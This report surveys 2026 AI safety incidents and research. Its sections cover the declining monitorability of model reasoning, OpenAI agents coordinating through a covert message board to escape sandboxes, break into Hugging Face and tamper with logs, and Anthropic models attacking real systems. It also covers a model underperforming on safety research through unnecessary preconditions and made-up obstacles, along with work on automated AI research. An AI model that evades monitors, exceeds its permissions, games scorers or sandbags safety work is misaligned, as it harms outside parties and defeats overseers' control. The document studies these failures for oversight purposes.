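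Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol when nobody asked it to hide anything. It wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. When the two models' reasoning was equally long, the gap narrowed or closed in most tests, but not in two. In one of those two, which used health questions, testers attributed an opinion to the patient. That opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them.

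OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning caused this. If so, a company can follow the rule and still lose much of the benefit. Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading the chain of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without any written reasoning.

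Some evidence supports the last of these. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing anything down, measuring difficulty by how long people would need. Mowshowitz puts the result at about 30 minutes and says he would have expected five to nine minutes, given the model's general ability. The institute warned that the figure may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

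Mowshowitz doubts that greater ability explains the whole decline. He points out that Astra's reasoning became less informative mainly in tests where a model might have something to hide, and that its control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, whereas earlier models' control shrank. He suspects that recurrent depth and the growing number of texts about monitoring in training data contributed. He would prefer the cause to be a mistake by OpenAI, since the company could correct that.

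The decline also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well have behaved better, but less informative reasoning would also reduce the number of flags that depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. Results based on actions are more trustworthy here. In one demanding test, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions still caught nearly all of Astra's attempts at sabotage.

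OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the decline, including training that encourages monitorable reasoning. It is also looking for monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its reasoning. It says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a limit, which it did not specify, unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned.

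## Can unreleased models safely be run with weakened safeguards?

Monitoring matters most when a company has switched off a model's other safeguards, which companies often do with models they have not released. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test this way and did not monitor the models' reasoning. The models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

### Why companies switch safeguards off

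A released model usually runs inside several layers of protection. Filters block some requests, standing instructions guide the model's behavior, and some products use a second model to check risky actions before they go ahead. Safety training is separate because it shapes the model's weights, so a company can keep it while removing all the other protections.

The best reason to remove safeguards is to find out what a model can do. A company that wants to know whether a model could break into a bank learns little from a test in which a filter blocks the first attempt. OpenAI therefore runs cybersecurity tests without its filters to measure a model's full ability, then uses the results to decide which safeguards the released version needs.

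Models also need a lot of freedom during training, because they have to practise with tools to learn to use a computer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes posts by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments where models practise. With so many people making changes, somebody will occasionally leave a gap in the safeguards.

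Staff want models to work without asking for approval at every step, but the permissions this requires can let a model act outside its task. OpenAI describes a model that found something it had been using was gone, began exploring other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. The company's new monitoring missed the incident, which OpenAI judged to be low severity.

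Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* objects that agents inside the companies work with broad permissions on the systems that will produce their successors. It adds that agents could exploit weaknesses in the monitoring, and that no federal rule requires companies to undergo an independent assessment.

These objections are stronger for some missing safeguards than for others. Filters and standing instructions change what a model does, so a company has to remove them to measure the model's full ability. A sealed network and a monitor that only watches don't change the result, as long as the monitor's verdict isn't used in the training score. So a company has a good reason to run a hacking test without filters, but not to run it unmonitored or with a route to the internet.

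### Apollo Research's two scenarios

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described the dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a year before most of the incidents. The paper argues that companies will first use their most advanced models internally, and may never release some of them. The most valuable use of such a model may be to automate the company's own AI research. This could extend a leading company's lead, and the company might release less to the public to keep its advantage.

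In one of the two main scenarios, a company unknowingly gives research work to a scheming model. The work gives the model access to more and more of the company's resources. If the model also does the safety research, the company is relying on it to report its own scheming.

In the other scenario, which does not require a misaligned model, AI speeds up a company's research so much that the company gains enormous economic and political power before anyone outside notices. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly.

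Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use, not just before release, and limit which employees can use the strongest models and for what. They also want companies to set up a dedicated team and a board to oversee internal use, and to draw up emergency plans with governments. They found that rules in other industries often cover who inside an organisation may handle dangerous things, such as new pesticides and biological agents, before they reach the market.

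Stix and colleagues admitted that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their models internally. They thought it plausible that companies applied little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but had no public evidence either way. They also deliberately left out many other kinds of misalignment. Most of the 2026 incidents were of these other kinds, since the models were trying to finish their assigned tasks and nobody has shown that they had a long-term plan.

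### METR's check on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provided much of the missing evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment. It divided the question much as a detective might:

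- **Means:** what harmful actions could the agents take?
- **Motive:** might they attempt them?
- **Opportunity:** could an attempt succeed against the company's safeguards?

The evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, agents escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves unauthorised access, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. The count doesn't measure how often this happens, because companies run agents on a huge number of tasks. But the incidents show that the behaviour also occurred outside artificial tests of whether a model would misbehave.

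METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have made it highly robust, so a company that seriously looked for it could probably have shut it down. Secure AI Now attributes this limit to the agents' lack of strategic judgment and reliability.

The published findings may be somewhat favorable to the companies, which could withdraw without explanation or remove details about themselves. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its conclusions. It also warned that rogue deployments could become much more robust within months.

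METR published this in May 2026. That same month, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another.

### The Hugging Face incident

The notes began because some training tasks were impossible. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it had no internet access and could not open them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online and failed. Four days later, another agent could not reach a file it needed, so it left a message asking other agents to upload the file. It used a shared internal service meant for something else, where other agents found the message and began to add their own.

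By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe several chances to stop what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed, but leaders who handled the later alerts did not grasp the significance |
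| June 27 | Probed the research network during a hacking test | Responders traced this to the test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the shared service, which they had controlled since late June | Took the service offline, closed some gaps and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board and got back online | Did not notice |
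| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 13–19 | Gained full control of a cluster of computers used for OpenAI's research | Followed up an alert on July 19 and began to stop the runs |

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face, and announced it the next day.

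OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. In each task, an agent attacks a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. The unreleased model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

About 1,200 agents used the new message board. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined in the activity against Hugging Face. They divided up the work and passed assignments down through other agents. One agent issued about a tenth of the assignments posted while it was active. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* points out that nobody had programmed that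 agent to act as a coordinator.

The message board made a weak sandbox much weaker. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If 1,200 agents are isolated from one another, about one will escape. But if that agent can leave directions for the others, they can all escape too.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole ExploitGym test. But some had read a public description of the test and learned that its scorer also checked how an agent had found the flag. So the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer, and some broke into Hugging Face to look for material that might help. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

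Impossible or nearly impossible tasks again played a large part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

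Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted permission to proceed, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. Other agents refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing a real person to ask for access, another rejected the idea. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Safety training evidently had some effect, but the few agents that refused could not stop hundreds of others.

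### Would ordinary safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had left out. When it repeated the hacking test with the standing instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them. Its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

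Both results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the safeguards work. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, and a new kind of attack might be harder to spot. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when agents can share what they find. If 600 of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack the infrastructure, six still would after the reduction, and one may be enough to show the rest how.

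The missing monitor is harder to excuse than the missing filters, because running it would not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the training of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every test. Yet in this test, a very capable model was asked to hack things with its filters off.

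Better monitoring might still have failed to stop the run. By June 27 responders already knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating and moving through the network, but the people on call let the test continue. Several people knew parts of what the agents were doing, but nobody with the power to stop the tests put those parts together. This account is more accurate than the one in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which describes two months in which nobody realised what the agents were doing.

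### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had already seen a model leave a sandbox, but in a test where it was asked to. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview got online in April, emailed the researcher running the test and published details of what it had done. This showed what the model could do, but was poor evidence that it would try to escape without being asked.

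The break-ins that Anthropic discovered after OpenAI's announcement were more worrying. They happened during exercises like those in ExploitGym, run on an outside partner's systems. The models still had their safety training, but not the filters and monitoring used with the public models. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the partner had left the connection open.

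Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models responded to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and in all four it continued. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
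- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public site for programmers. It first reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

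A fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this case the least.

In July Anthropic thought these cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

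Anthropic changed its mind mainly because of experiments in which it restarted a model partway through an incident and altered the evidence the model saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but mostly went ahead anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of that evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise the evidence as a sign of a real system.

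In one of these tests, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model decided to stop in the original run, but it kept attacking the target in most reruns, so that decision may have been partly luck.

Anthropic calls the two underlying problems biased reasoning, where a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, where it keeps trying even when it might do harm. In a simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true.

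In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered much less serious. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, models ran commands on a university's server, submitted a real government form and obtained public data without paying the required fee. Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide.

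The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But Haiku sent it on July 18, and Anthropic did not find it until September 28. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says US officials responded by requiring AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

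### Careless engineering or misaligned models?

Much of what went wrong was ordinary carelessness. Anthropic and its partner did not check that a network meant to be isolated actually was. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented all four of its break-ins. OpenAI set impossible tasks, and it resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

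But carelessness better explains how the models were able to do harm than why they did it. An open connection did not force Opus 4.7 to keep attacking a company it knew was real, and a poorly designed test did not force hundreds of agents to join a break-in that many of them recognised as out of bounds.

The first agents to look for a way out at OpenAI were working on a spreadsheet and a protein database, not on hacking tests, where a model might reasonably think it is supposed to break in. Newsbeast quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, as saying that this suggests the problem has deeper roots.

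The two explanations are also connected, because faulty training tasks can produce misaligned models. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of the probing, and a model that is rewarded for using a gap in its sandbox learns to look for gaps.

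Anthropic did not find the same pattern in its own training. It found examples of biased reasoning, but they did not become more frequent during reinforcement learning, and the company could not identify a single cause. More alignment training seemed to reduce the problem.

The evidence supports both explanations, though for a fairly limited kind of misalignment. Anthropic found no sign that its models had aims beyond the assigned exercise, cooperated with other agents or tried to avoid oversight. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, cooperated on a large scale, and some dropped their own tasks to gather passwords and access for the group. Some also tried to tamper with logs, which Greenblatt describes as part of the effort to fool the scorer. Tampering with logs to fool a scorer is better than doing it to hide from people, but it takes much the same skills.

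People who studied the incident closely do not find this comforting. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI limited their access to one week of the agents' activity. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that, compared with incidents six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

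That figure is an impression, and it is hard to know what half of a takeover would look like. The agents also got in one another's way, misunderstood how they were being scored and lost their access once OpenAI acted. But the incident supports METR's warning from May. For more than a week, hundreds of agents pursued a joint project that no human knew about, though this was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had authorised the test runs. The agents also gained control of part of the company's research infrastructure, which a robust rogue deployment would need.

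Whether repairs will last depends on which explanation is closer to the truth. If the main problem was carelessness, sealed networks and better alerts should largely solve it. But if the models tend to look for ways around whatever blocks them, each repair will work only until a more capable model finds another gap.

### What the companies have changed

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the "offline world" that OpenAI built to train its frontier models without live internet access. Agents can search this large stored copy of web material without accessing a real site. The company announced the policy on October 23, after a further escape in September led it to pause training. Anthropic began cutting off live access about two weeks before that announcement and now does so for all its internal evaluations.

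OpenAI had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and checking identities. When it had its own agents attack the new setup, they found flaws in almost every one of these connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents also escaped from the simulated computers meant to contain them, and others found a hidden way to communicate. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws. It is better for the company to find flaws this way than to learn of them from Hugging Face, but finding so many suggests that there are more.

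Monitoring now covers far more of the work. OpenAI requires it for all training and testing with tools that involves models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of the stronger Astra models with tools. Detectors first check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the response could take an hour. That would have been quick enough for the July attack, which took days, but it may be too slow for a faster model.

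Control Room, OpenAI's new service for stopping jobs, would have made little difference on June 27, because the people on call decided to let the run continue. OpenAI also has new rules on who must be told about an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These are less technically impressive but address that failure more directly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes similar steps. The company has extended monitoring to most internal use of agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

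These measures take money and time. Many of OpenAI's Astra tests and training jobs were delayed while staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety gained would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI found a cheaper approach, which takes the models offline but keeps the researchers connected. This is less secure because a model might use any of the researchers' connections. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, since some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

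These changes probably make running today's models without filters much safer than it was in July. A test like ExploitGym now runs in a better-sealed network with a monitor, so a model would have to get past both to escape. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around its security, but admits that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

The monitors can also be misled by a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the break-ins. Those that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But those that review the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. METR had the same problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to search OpenAI's records. Hjalmar Wijk, its chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents'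 own explanations. The three investigators had no practical alternative, because they had far too much material to read themselves. They noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

Offline training is also less realistic. A model that behaves well with stored pages may behave differently when it can send a form to a real police department. Anthropic has asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of live internet access in tests against the danger. OpenAI says it will restore access once its safeguards justify it, but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

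Until then, a model may first get access to the live internet when employees start using it, by which point it can also reach the company's source code and internal messages. At least one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October happened during this kind of use. A researcher was working with Mythos 5 when the model got data from a state agency's database without paying for it. A sealed network cannot prevent such cases, because the model needs internet access for this work.

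## Is it safe to let models build their successors?

AI companies let internal models work on their source code and research computers partly so that the models can help develop the next ones. Companies already give models a large and growing share of this work, but none has reached full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its successor without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called that "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" and says that today's models cannot do it but future ones may soon be able to.

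People worry about letting models build their successors for two reasons. If each model helps produce the next one sooner, staff may have too little time to check a model before it starts work on its successor, even if every model behaves well. A flawed or unwilling model could also damage its successor, or the research meant to make its successor safe, even if the company moves slowly.

### What the companies hand over

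Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how much of its own work the company has automated, starting with programming. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Claude also reviews proposed changes to the company's code before they take effect. Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

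Claude can also run experiments. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured success on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

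Training tasks and safety tests are also largely code, so a model that writes most of a company's code presumably writes parts of them. OpenAI staff have used models to build sabotage tests and to train other models to evade monitors, which tests how good the monitors are.

People still mostly decide which problems to work on. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment on 129 occasions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

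A model can unintentionally pass a flaw to its successor. Suppose a model writes a grader that gives full marks to unfinished work that looks finished. A successor trained with that grader learns to make unfinished work look finished, and may then write graders that are even easier to fool. Anthropic says the rare misalignment in today's models could compound this way, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control.

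### When the gains compound and when they fade

Whether AI research speeds up without limit depends on two quantities: how much each new model speeds up research, and how much more work the next model takes. In the simplest case,

time to build the next model = time to build the last one × (growth in work ÷ growth in research speed)

Suppose the first model takes 12 months to build, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. The table shows what happens if each model takes 20% more work than the last, and if each takes twice as much.

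| Model | Months, if the work grows by 20% each time | Months, if the work doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.6 | 16 |
| Third | 7.7 | 21.3 |
| Fourth | 6.1 | 28.4 |
| Fifth | 4.9 | 37.9 |

If each model takes 20% more work to build than the last, the gains compound. On paper, the company would build infinitely many models within five years, but in practice it would first hit some limit, such as a shortage of chips. If each model takes twice as much work as the last, progress slows down even though every model is a better researcher than the one before.

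The steps that AI does not speed up can also limit progress. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 20% at their old pace, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would go just five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

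Slow human review is a safeguard as well as a bottleneck. If a company spends 10 months building a model and 2 months checking it, skipping the checks would save a sixth of the time. Once AI has cut the building time to 2 months, skipping them would save half. So the temptation to skip the checks grows as building speeds up, and the checks get harder as models become more capable. This is one reason Amodei wants a required wait before a stronger model can be used in research.

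### How far it has gone

Anthropic has published more figures than most companies on using models to build their successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports some later figures, as does Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness | Source |
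|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase | More than 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025 | Counts trivial and important lines equally | Anthropic |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times as much as in 2024 | Measures quantity, not quality | Anthropic |
| Staff estimates of their own output, compared with having no AI | About 4 times in March, about 12 times by autumn with the best internal model | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them | Anthropic, The Indian Express |
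| Research work that Claude does from start to finish | Almost none early in 2026, about a quarter by August | People still supervise it | Rodriguez |

None of these measures how fast the models are improving. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their own in late 2025.

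The staff estimates are compatible with a much smaller change in the pace of research. If AI made about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the company would move only twice as fast. The estimates are also rough. The March figure is the median answer of 130 people on research teams, while the autumn figure is an average based partly on informal Slack polls. The rise between them may therefore be partly due to differences in who answered.

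OpenAI classifies its models by how much they could help with AI research. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at this level. Outsiders can tell from this rating roughly how good the assistant is, but not how much faster OpenAI's research has become. The company says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, and that it wants to use this researcher for deep learning and alignment.

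Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Outsiders can conclude little from this remark because it is not a measurement.

### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. The company rated the catastrophic risk as low, with less confidence than before.

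The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold. The company wants to know when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its May review, METR had instead considered whether a model could automate research in any key field. According to The Next Web, Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds before the August report, and the models had become too good for the company's existing tests to measure them well.

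A threshold based on pace has a clear advantage over those tests, because a model can do very well on a set of research problems without changing how fast the company progresses, and a company can speed up a lot with models that still need supervision. But it takes months of results to establish that the pace of progress has doubled, and by then the company may have trained several stronger models. The measured change also depends on which earlier period the company compares itself with, and on how much of the change it attributes to AI.

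Anthropic solved the timing problem by looking ahead. In a November 10 filing for its stock market listing, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The safety report for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible, since the safety report covered one model while the filing considered the company's future progress.

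Counting expected progress is the more cautious approach, since a warning is most useful in advance. But crossing a threshold should also change what a company does. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had planned to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers by the time it crossed this threshold, and to monitor everything in its own AI development. The filing said only that the company was evaluating the implications. Anthropic's security was still at or just below SL3 in December, well short of the level meant to stop the most capable states.

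### METR's November review

METR had studied the same question with much better access. From mid-August to late October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and surveys of how much AI was helping each team. On November 5, METR published both a review of the August report and the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

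METR judged that the July models posed a low risk but might have crossed the warning threshold, and it said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on everything it saw, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

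The index includes models that Anthropic has not released. The later internal models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with the Mythos class, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who saw only the public models could believe that, as Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's best guess, as Rodriguez reports it, is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The timing fits, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but they do not easily explain why it has lasted.

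There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. If he allows for that, the index shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast.
- Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when METR compares its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests.
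- The measurements cover tasks that are easy to grade, such as programming problems with a right answer. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.
- New methods can speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models.

Buck Shlegeris, who studies AI risk, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic had left in. The redactions are the hardest limit for outsiders to get around. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of its reasoning about how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR says this evidence made it take the estimate of a doubling more seriously, but that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

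Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make its work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a fair reason to keep the details from rivals, but a weaker one for keeping them from a government regulator, who could read them in private.

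It is almost impossible to tell whether the July models had crossed the line. The August report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, but the data are too uncertain to distinguish that from 2, or from 1.6. If only the part of the increase due to AI counts, and that part is 80%, the figure would be about 1.8. Anthropic's statement was therefore defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the line.

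METR thought the warning threshold had been crossed but still rated the risk as low, because most of the speed-up came from people using AI as an assistant. Models could not yet make very important contributions to training on their own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in several parts of the process, and METR expects fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon.

METR also looked for limits that would make the gains fade, such as shortages of data or computing power, or ideas becoming harder to find. It found nothing likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is evidence that the gains will compound, though METR said its view of the limits had changed several times as it learned more.

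The report changed the minds of some people who had followed the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He said he had been seriously wrong, and now finds it considerably more likely that superintelligence will arrive within one or two years. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures for automated research and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. His projection relies on only a few months of data, but the safety of letting models build their successors will remain an important question unless the trend slows a great deal.

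### A model that did worse work on safety research

The second worry, that a model might damage the research meant to make its successors safe, used to be mostly theoretical. OpenAI found a real case in 2026 and published a study of it in November.

The company first noticed the problem on August 20. Researchers who used GPT-6 Astra for safety work complained that it added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project to measure sabotage by models was stuck for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched models.

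To test this, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese report on the study, the two tasks in a pair used code with the same technical content and differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. OpenAI then scored the work against a checklist that Astra could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

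This is strong evidence that the framing itself mattered, because the safety tasks were no harder than the tasks they were matched with. Both scores are low, though, so the result applies more to difficult work than to routine requests.

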